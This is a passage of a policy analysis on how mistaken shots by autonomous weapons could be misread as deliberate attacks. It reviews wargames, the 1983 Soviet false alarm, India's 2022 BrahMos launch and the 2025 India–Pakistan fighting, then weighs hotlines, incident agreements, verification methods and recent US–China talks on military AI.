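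The teams may also have had good reasons to treat the two versions alike. The briefing didn't separate false alarms from misses, and even a system that is right 97% of the time would misjudge about six contacts in 200. A team that expected many encounters could reasonably have expected either version to make a mistake.

The players in this game were on the side that fired the weapon and knew it had malfunctioned, so they did not have to work out why it fired. The result is more useful for understanding the next stage of a crisis. It suggests that a government whose weapon has killed people by mistake will base its next move largely on how the victim reacts.

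The teams' choices also depended on their own inclinations. Of the teams that chose aggressive actions in the first round, 94% chose aggressive actions in the second, as did 65% of those that had first chosen de-escalatory ones. Lamparth and colleagues counted economic sanctions and foreign intelligence gathering as aggressive, so both figures make the teams sound more warlike than they were.

### Wargames with autonomous systems and unknown AI

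*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory RAND report, describes a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. This supports the worry that machines can act before leaders have decided what they want, but that is a different problem from misclassifying a target.

Players in this game also signaled resolve and commitment by changing how much autonomy their systems had. That could make it harder to convince a rival that a later mistake was an accident. If a government has put its coastal battery in automatic mode as a warning, and the battery then shoots down a patrol aircraft by mistake, the rival may think the government has carried out its threat.

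RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. This is plausible, but the wargame can't show how often machines would misread signals. A single game also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether forces under closer human control would have escalated less.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* did use comparison groups. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience played officials of Green, a fictional nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a territorial dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One received an estimate of how much AI Purple used in its military and government, and the other was told that this was unknown. Purple's moves followed a script that became more violent over three rounds:

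1. In a crisis short of war, players chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options.
2. After Purple had struck an airfield and a naval base in the ally's territory, killing four of Green's military advisers, players chose a military response and the part of Purple's military network to attack.
3. After Purple had attacked much more widely, including Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites, players chose again.

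The groups did not differ significantly in their overall strategy, the average severity of their first responses, their choice of targets, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. But in the third round, players who didn't know about Purple's AI chose significantly more aggressive conventional attacks. Some argued that a stronger attack would prevent a longer war.

This is some evidence that uncertainty about a rival's AI is dangerous after fighting has begun. However, CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups. Even if AI made no difference to any of them, six independent comparisons would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. CSIS calls for more observations and more players from outside the United States.

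The game also did not test the uncertainty that an unexpected shootdown creates, because Purple's attacks were deliberate and players who took them as hostile were right. The players did face something close to that uncertainty in the first round, when they disagreed about whether Purple was hostile. They also worried that Purple's automated warning systems might mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack, but both groups still recommended the flights to see what Purple was doing.

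Experts have also gamed encounters between US and Chinese uncrewed systems in a tabletop exercise run by CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution. According to Breaking Defense, participants worried about both collisions and algorithm-driven escalation. They discussed how to reduce these risks, so the exercise provides informed opinion about remedies but doesn't measure how likely a misreading is.

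### Losing a drone and losing a crew

The wargames that The Forge cited as evidence of restraint come from Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a US response. In the scenario, a fictional state called Katunia had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft with a missile over a neighbouring ally. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was crewed and all four people aboard had died.

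All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended military strikes, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the three teams recommending strikes would have been exactly these three only one time in 35. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force. One of them concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Two of the teams that lost a crew also planned to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

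Because seven teams is a small sample, Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths don't explain the whole difference.

Two shootdowns by Turkey in 2015 fit this pattern. Russia publicly ignored the loss of a drone in October, but after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet in November, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. However, Russia may have had other reasons for responding differently.

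Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. The total risk of escalation depends on both effects. If drones doubled shootdowns but cut each one's chance of escalating by two-thirds, the expected number of escalations would fall by a third. If they quadrupled shootdowns with the same cut in that chance, the expected number would rise by a third.

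Lin-Greenberg's wargame scenario gave players no reason to suspect a software error, so the games cannot show whether suspecting one would have restrained the teams that wanted to strike. RAND's wargame suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, which gives states a reason to keep sending crews into disputed areas.

### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Tensions were already high after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

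The satellites were designed to detect the heat of missile exhaust. By most accounts, sunlight reflecting off high clouds reached their sensors at an unusual angle, and the software classified it as missile launches. The system reported the false alarm with high confidence, and an autonomous weapon could make the same kind of error.

Petrov had several reasons to doubt the report. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, the satellite system was new, and operators who checked its images could not see any missiles. Ground radars, which would have detected real missiles several minutes later, also found nothing. He reported a false alarm, although he later said he had been far from certain.

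Bayes' rule shows why the number of missiles was useful evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the alarm alone implied a 50% chance of an attack. If 1% of real attacks would begin with only five missiles, and 50% of faults would produce about that many, the count lowers the chance of an attack to 2%. A mistaken shot at a patrol aircraft would not reassure a rival in the same way, because a real attack might well begin with a single shootdown.

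The US government did not know about the alarm at the time and could not have explained it. The Soviet Union avoided escalation because Petrov questioned the label and radar, a different kind of sensor, did not confirm it. It is unclear how close the alarm brought the two countries to war, since Petrov could not launch anything himself and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation.

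The case shows that, in a tense period, a machine can misclassify harmless data as a nuclear attack. But the error was in the Soviet Union's own warning system, and no American weapon had fired. Soviet officers had to decide whether an attack was happening, whereas a state that has lost an aircraft has to decide whether the shootdown was deliberate.

### India's accidental missile launch in March 2022

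On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile crossed into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, about 120 km from the border. It flew faster than sound and was in the air for about seven minutes. It carried no warhead and killed nobody.

Pakistan's air force tracked the missile from India, but its course was confusing. It first seemed to be heading for an Indian test range, then turned into Pakistan. Radar could not show whether someone had ordered the launch or what the missile was carrying. After the crash, Pakistani investigators could see that it was unarmed but still did not know why India had fired it.

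India gave no public explanation for two days. Pakistan announced the intrusion on 10 March and demanded answers. On 11 March India blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and expressed regret. In August the Indian Air Force instead blamed three officers for departing from standard procedures and said the government had dismissed them. Pakistan had asked for a joint investigation and rejected the results of India's internal one.

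Bloomberg News, citing unnamed sources, reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because something about the launch seemed wrong. Neither government has published records that confirm this.

Restraint was easier because there was only one missile, it was unarmed, nobody died, and no wider attack followed. The two countries were also not in a crisis, since they had renewed a ceasefire in Kashmir the year before. In February 2019, when their air forces were bombing each other's territory, the same missile would have been much more alarming.

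India did not explain the launch until two days later, so its explanation cannot be why Pakistan did not retaliate immediately. Pakistan's leaders held back while they still had good reason to suspect that the launch was deliberate. Their restraint is evidence against the idea that nuclear-armed states will automatically treat an unexplained weapon as an attack. But this was one incident, and a mistaken shootdown during a crisis would lack most of the features that made it easy to wait.

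The launch shows that a government may give a wrong or incomplete first explanation even for a simple human mistake. It did not involve an autonomous weapon or a classification error. If a neural network had made the error, investigators might have taken longer to find the cause, so a government under pressure would have had even more reason to announce one before it was sure.

### The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025

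On 7 May 2025, India attacked sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir in response to a massacre of tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. Both sides then used large numbers of drones. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in one night. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian loitering munitions, drones that search for a target and crash into it. On 10 May, India struck Pakistani air bases, Pakistan attacked Indian bases, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire.

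An Indian military spokesperson said that Pakistan had probably sent the drones to test air defences and gather intelligence. A drone sent to make a radar reveal itself can look much like one sent to destroy it, and a defender who mistakes the first for the second may respond too strongly. Pakistan's defence minister also publicly denied attacks that India had reported on 8 May.

No public investigation has shown that India or Pakistan misread a drone's purpose and escalated because of it. Neither government has published evidence that an autonomous weapon misclassified a target. Some loitering munitions can home in on radar signals autonomously, but it is not publicly known how much autonomy the ones used in May 2025 had. India called its strikes on air bases a response to Pakistani drone and missile attacks. That may have been its real reason, a justification for strikes it had already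 planned, or both.

Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said in a July 2025 television interview that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a BrahMos missile approaching an air base near Islamabad carried a nuclear warhead. If this is true, Pakistan faced a dangerous classification problem, but the missile was part of a deliberate attack. As a politician speaking after a war, Sanaullah may also have had reasons to exaggerate the danger.

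The fighting partly fits Lin-Greenberg's argument. Each side reported destroying many of the other's drones, and these losses do not appear to have caused a major escalation by themselves. But heavy drone use did not keep the conflict limited, since missile strikes on air bases followed within three days.

### Language models playing national leaders

Researchers have also had language models play the leaders in a crisis. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and argue that nobody yet knows what causes escalation in such games. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) tested whether an AI could play Russia in an Arctic conflict with NATO realistically enough to convince experts. Whether AI can play human leaders in general realistically is still an open question.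 When Lamparth and colleagues gave their wargame to three OpenAI models, describing all the players as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the results, but simulating a longer discussion made the decisions more aggressive. Those models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), people playing China attacked two Taiwanese-held island groups when an AI council ran the US side, but backed down against a human council. The report suggests that the AI had seemed more anxious to avoid a confrontation, an impression a timid human council could also have given. These games provide little evidence about target classifiers, which label sensor data and do not negotiate, make threats or decide whether to retaliate.

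### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the evidence by how directly it tests the claim that unpredictable classification causes misperception, starting with the most direct:

| Evidence | Machine error | Judging whether an attack was real or planned | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI weapon wargame (Lamparth and colleagues) | An AI defence system wrongly fires on boats | Not tested; players knew it was an error | Nobody played the victim |
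| BrahMos launch, 2022 | None; officers broke procedure | Pakistan had to judge an unexplained missile | No AI, no deaths and no crisis |
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | Satellite system classified sunlight as missiles | Petrov had to judge whether the missiles existed | No weapon fired |
| Autonomous systems wargame (RAND) | None among the main findings; speed caused escalation | Not measured | One game, no comparison |
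| Drone shootdown games and survey (Lin-Greenberg) | None in the scenario | Not tested | Measures the effect of what was lost |
| Unknown AI wargame (CSIS) | None in the scenario | Players disagreed about the rival's intentions in the first round | Few players, many comparisons |
| India–Pakistan fighting, 2025 | None documented | Both sides had to judge the purpose of drones | Conflicting accounts, few public records |
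| Language models as leaders | Varies | Models decide, not human leaders | Unclear whether models behave like leaders |

This section starts with the study by Lamparth and colleagues because it is the only one here that varied an AI weapon's stated reliability and then had the weapon kill a rival's people. Starting with the BrahMos launch would also be reasonable, since it is more relevant to misperception. Neither is an example of a state misreading a machine's mistake as a planned attack. The evidence supports separate parts of the argument, such as that machines misclassify harmless signals and that deaths make retaliation more likely, but not the whole sequence.

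The lack of a known disaster is not strong evidence of safety either, because there is no public record of a crisis in which an autonomous weapon mistakenly fired on a nuclear-armed rival. Even if there had been 20 such crises and none had led to war, the chance of war in each could still be as high as 14%, assuming the crises were independent. Testers use the same calculation for a set of trials with no failures.

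None of these studies measured how much a victim's belief in a planned attack changes when the weapon that fired was autonomous instead of crewed. They also didn't test whether a known error rate makes an accident more believable, whether a second identical shot looks like a repeated fault or a campaign, or whether the victim would believe the weapon's records. The Bayesian examples in the previous section depend on these quantities, so they use invented numbers.

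Researchers could measure some of them with a fairly cheap survey. They could tell military officers that a rival's battery had shot down one of their patrol aircraft, then ask how likely it was that the rival's government had planned it. One group would read that a crew fired, another that an autonomous weapon with a low error rate fired, and a third that an autonomous weapon with a high error rate fired. If the answers typically varied by about 25 percentage points within each group, about 100 officers per group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 10 points. The total of 300 officers would be about twice as many as Lin-Greenberg surveyed.

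## What states can do to lower the risk

No experiment has shown which measures would stop a mistaken shot from leading to war, so each has to be judged by what it would change in a crisis like the hypothetical coastal shootdown. Some measures would make the shot less likely. Others would only help the rival recognise it as a mistake, and would have to do so before the rival retaliated, which took three hours in that scenario.

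### Limits before the shot

The battery's missiles reach 40 km. If commanders let it fire automatically only at aircraft within 15 km, the automatic zone shrinks to about 14% of its former area. An aircraft flying straight in at 250 metres a second takes 100 seconds to cross the outer 25 km, so the operator has that long to call it by radio, instead of ten seconds to stop a launch. The drawback is that a bomber could launch its own missile from outside the zone, where the battery can fire at the bomber only if the operator orders it.

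Limiting how long a weapon stays in automatic mode reduces the number of encounters. In the earlier example, 50 patrols during a crisis gave a 5% chance of a mistaken shot. If commanders switch on automatic mode for only the ten patrols when they most expect an attack, the chance falls to 1%. But a rival that knew this would also think an error less likely, so after a shootdown it would put the chance that the attack was planned at 90% instead of 64%.

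Limits on target type can fail because they may depend on the classifier. An instruction to attack only bombers would not have saved the patrol aircraft, because the software had classified it as one. A limit on measured speed is safer. No patrol aircraft flies at 600 metres a second, so a battery that fired automatically only at faster objects would not have fired on it, whatever its label. Many cruise missiles are also slower than that, so a human would have to approve shots at them.

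Commanders could also make the battery stop after each engagement until a human renews its permission to fire. This would have protected the rescue helicopter, though not the patrol aircraft. In the earlier example, a second shootdown raised the rival's belief in a planned attack to 97%. Pausing after every shot could let later missiles through during a raid, so commanders might let the battery keep firing at objects above the speed limit.

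A mistaken shot near a rival's nuclear forces would do so much harm that the confidence a weapon should need before firing may be higher than testing can verify. A stricter threshold in these areas therefore means that a human has to approve every shot. Commanders also need to know where the areas are. The rival won't disclose its submarines' routes, and a published map of restricted zones would reveal what the defender knows about those routes. Large zones covering whole stretches of sea would reveal less.

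States should apply the same caution when they retaliate, so that they do not destroy a nuclear-warning radar, as the rival did in the hypothetical case. Planners could keep a list of such sites and require senior approval for any strike near one.

Requiring human approval for ambiguous tracks could lower the risk, but how much depends on how the weapon recognises ambiguity. The classifier gave the patrol aircraft a score of 0.99, so a rule that sent only low scores to the operator would not have covered it. Commanders could instead require approval whenever certain facts coincide, such as heavy rain, no transponder reply and no other sign of an attack, regardless of the classifier's score.

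### The first hours after a shot

In the hypothetical case, reports took ten minutes to reach the two capitals, and the defender announced a malfunction after an hour. A direct line between the regional commands could carry a message within minutes. The defender would not yet know whether software, a sensor or an officer had caused the shot. It should not guess, because it might later have to change its explanation, as India did after the BrahMos launch. But it could tell the rival that the government had not ordered an attack, that automatic fire was off along the whole coast, and that a rescue helicopter could approach.

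Lawfare has suggested two Cold War models for such a channel between the United States and China. The 1963 Hotline Agreement set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Including unexplained incidents is useful because each side must notify the other even before anyone has found the cause. A similar rule for autonomous weapons could cover any engagement that no human specifically ordered.

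A hotline is useless if nobody answers it. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call. The two countries agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023 but made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. An agreement could at least require duty officers to answer and to make regular test calls.

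Preserved records would make an admission of error more credible. Suppose a state that had made an honest mistake could produce convincing records 90% of the time. If a state that had planned the attack could fake such records 60% of the time, seeing them would lower the rival's estimate of the chance that the attack was planned only from 64% to 54%. If a planned attacker could fake them only 10% of the time, the estimate would fall to 16%. The defender will want to repair the software quickly, since other batteries may have the same fault, but it should first copy the old version and its settings, or nobody will be able to reproduce the decision.

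### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after years of collisions and near misses between their ships and aircraft. It did not limit how many ships either side could have. It set rules for how crews should behave when they met, and an autonomous version would have to turn those rules into something software can follow:

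| The 1972 agreement | What an autonomous version would have to add |
|---|---|
| Ships keep well clear of each other, and aircraft commanders use great caution near the other side | Distances and speeds in numbers, because a classifier can't apply "caution" |
| No simulated attacks, such as aiming weapons at a passing ship | A ban on flights meant to provoke automatic fire |
| Ships announce their manoeuvres with agreed signals | Signals that software can recognise, and a way to reach the human in charge |
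| Notice, usually three to five days ahead, of dangerous activities at sea | Notice of areas where weapons may fire without human approval |
| Naval attachés exchange information about incidents | Preserved logs, and engineers who can discuss them |
| The two sides meet every year to review how the agreement is working | Extra meetings after major software updates |

Some of these additions would be hard to agree on. A shared signal meaning "on patrol, do not fire" would protect real patrols, but a bomber on its way to attack could send it too. If a state announced the zones where its weapons fire automatically, its rival would know which areas to avoid, but an attacker would also learn where the state has batteries.

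The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement defines aircraft as crewed, so it doesn't protect drones. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on a US drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* points out that this would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. Changing the definition would extend the agreement's protection to drones, but wouldn't by itself set rules for how an autonomous weapon should behave.

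Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 agreement. It would be a forum where states share information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning, and Horowitz suggests building it on existing US–China talks about incidents at sea. This proposal is more modest than the measures in the table above, because states could share information without accepting any rule of behaviour. It would be easier to agree on, but it would have prevented the coastal shootdown only if the information had led one side to change its patrols or settings.

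Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* summarises the argument for acting now, while the technology is mature enough for military use but future systems are still uncertain enough for rules to influence them. The same uncertainty makes detailed rules hard to write. Negotiators today would have no record comparable to the years of collisions that informed the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement.

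Little preparatory work has been done on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems. Founders Pledge, a charity, gave CNAS $100,000 to study them. Its report *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a CNAS workshop where one participant thought people had spent more hours on these measures that day than in all the time before it. CNAS later published *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report on such measures for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific.

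An incidents agreement would probably work best before a crisis becomes severe. Scenario exercises suggest such measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, according to War on the Rocks. The Cold War agreement didn't stop Soviet warships from deliberately bumping two US warships in the Black Sea in 1988, in waters the Soviet Union claimed. Rules against accidents don't restrain a government that wants a collision, though they can make it easier to tell that the collision was deliberate.

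### Showing a rival how the weapon behaves

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists what affects whether an agreement is feasible: clear limits, the ability to comply and to check that others do, and the number of countries that need to take part. Compliance is hard to check for autonomous weapons. Satellites can count missile silos, but a battery that waits for an operator's approval before firing looks the same from above as one that doesn't.

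A state could try to prove its claims in several ways:

| Method | What it would reveal | How an update could void it | How it could help an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | How the weapon reacted to particular approaches | The battery in the field may run a different version | It shows which approaches draw no fire |
| Shared test standards | How each state measures errors, and the rates it claims | The rates describe the old version | Published limits show when the weapon holds fire |
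| Third-party inspection | Whether outsiders confirm the claims | The state can load new software after the visit | A leak could expose the classifier's worst errors |
| Tamper-evident logs | What the weapon recorded in one incident | Engineers can't replay the decision without the old version | Sensor data and scores show what the weapon takes for a target |

#### Demonstrations

Suppose the defender invites the rival's officers to watch the unloaded battery track 50 patrol flights, and it never orders a launch. By the calculation testers use, this shows only that the error rate for such flights is below about 5.8%. The defender also chose the weather conditions for the demonstration and might have raised the firing threshold that day.

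A demonstration would convince the rival more if it chose the approaches and flew its own aircraft, but it would then learn what the battery ignores. European states, the United States and Canada do something similar under the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building rules that includes demonstrations of new types of major weapons. Visitors can learn a good deal about a new tank or aircraft by seeing it, but they would learn almost nothing about a launcher's classifier that way.

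#### Shared test standards

Two states could agree on a test method without showing each other their weapons. Each would then publish a claim in the same form, for example that it is 95% confident its air defense battery labels at most 1 in 50,000 airliners hostile in rain up to 10 mm an hour. The rival would still have to trust the number, but it would know what the number meant. Sharing the method is fairly safe, but sharing the conditions is riskier, because an enemy that knows the battery holds fire in heavier rain could wait for such rain to attack.

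*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side of the talks, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced AI models before release. He seems to have meant commercial models rather than weapons.

#### Third-party inspection

A neutral team could examine the software in secret and report only whether it met the claim. For a neural network, the team would have to rely on testing, with its usual limits. It would also need to know that the batteries in the field ran the same software.

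Cryptographic fingerprints could help inspectors check whether each battery runs the declared software. A fingerprint is a short string of characters computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. The string reveals nothing useful about the classifier, so inspectors could compare fingerprints without taking the software away. If a state secretly runs other software on four of its twenty batteries, inspectors who check five at random have a 72% chance of finding at least one of the four. But the state controls the hardware that reports the fingerprint, and it can change the software the day after an inspection.

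Inspectors could more easily check a simpler claim, such as that a physical switch blocks a second launch until a person resets it. They could examine the switch and its wiring without seeing the classifier, and a software update would not affect the switch. But even this check would reveal to an enemy that the battery pauses after one shot.

#### Tamper-evident logs

A battery can store a fingerprint of each record inside the next one. If someone later alters a record, its fingerprint no longer matches the stored one, and correcting the stored one creates a mismatch in the record after that. The state could send the newest fingerprint to the rival or a neutral body every minute. After an incident, it would hand over the relevant records, and the recipient could use the fingerprints it already held to check that nobody had changed the records since those fingerprints were sent. The fingerprints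 should go through a headquarters, since a signal sent directly from the battery could give away its position.

This proves only that nobody has changed the records since the battery wrote them, and they could have been false from the start. An officer could have ordered the attack by telephone, or someone could have fed the battery false data to make a planned attack look like an error. Disclosing the full records would also show the enemy which combination of speed, height and echo led to a score of 0.99. The defender could limit what the enemy learns by disclosing only the records for one contact, or by showing the sensor data only to a neutral expert.

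Logs still seem the most promising of these methods for a crisis, because a state can keep them secret until a mistake has happened. The other three require a state to disclose something in advance, when it has the least reason to. Nuclear-armed states do not appear to have tried any of the four on an autonomous weapon's classifier.

### Existing declarations and channels

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023, and sixty countries have endorsed it, according to Horowitz. It calls for well-defined uses, rigorous testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It isn't legally binding and doesn't provide for inspections. China and Russia had not endorsed it as of late 2024, so it did not cover the rivalries in which a misread shot would be most dangerous.

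In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers the last step in the coastal case, a leader's decision whether to launch, but does not prevent the battery from firing by itself.

#### The US–China AI channel

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange by November, according to a White House fact sheet reported in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry described the agreement in similar terms. The governments have not published a definition of "incident". The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought it unclear how either side would assure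 the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal with problems such as AI agents breaking into websites or a cyberattack shutting down a hospital, so it may not be meant for a shootdown. One thought that incidents affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The talks are also part of the two countries' trade consultations, under which they held their first AI dialogue in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

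States could use a channel reserved for AI incidents only after someone knew that AI had caused the incident. Lawfare's other suggestion, an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing hotlines, would avoid this problem. Military officers could report a shootdown at once, and engineers could join the discussion when they knew more.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but as of early December there appears to be no public report that they held or postponed it.

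Trump and Xi discussed AI in person on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said more narrowly that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The first version might require a person to approve the battery's shot, but under the second the battery could fire automatically, because firing one missile at one aircraft is hardly a major operation.

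No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, published by Centrum.cz, asked whether a commander would have to confirm each attack or only approve the whole operation. The US government has not said which would be required.

#### China's and Russia's positions

China's account of the Shenzhen meeting was more general. Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. China's foreign ministry also said that China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

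China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons would still allow many of them. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China described the "unacceptable" weapons it proposed to ban as having five features: they are lethal, have no human control at any stage, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The coastal battery has an operator who can stop it, so it would probably remain legal.

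China and the United States also hold military talks that are better suited to handling a shootdown than the AI channel is. Officers met in Shanghai on 18–20 November to review their rules for air and sea encounters, according to World Journal's *與川習會同時 美中兩軍上海會晤 磋商海空相遇準則* (2026). Earlier that month, defence officials met in Washington to discuss crisis communication, and the two governments are preparing a memorandum on it. Either set of talks could naturally include uncrewed and autonomous systems, but the published accounts don't mention them.

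Russia opposes new rules for autonomous weapons and voted against a 2024 UN General Assembly resolution calling for further talks on them. On 19 November 2026, it joined China and the United States in a declaration that promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) doesn't mention AI or set a timetable, and President Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

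Russia and the United States still have the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Extending its definition of aircraft to include uncrewed ones would be a much smaller step than negotiating a new treaty, and it would let their navies discuss autonomous weapons at the yearly meeting the agreement already provides for.
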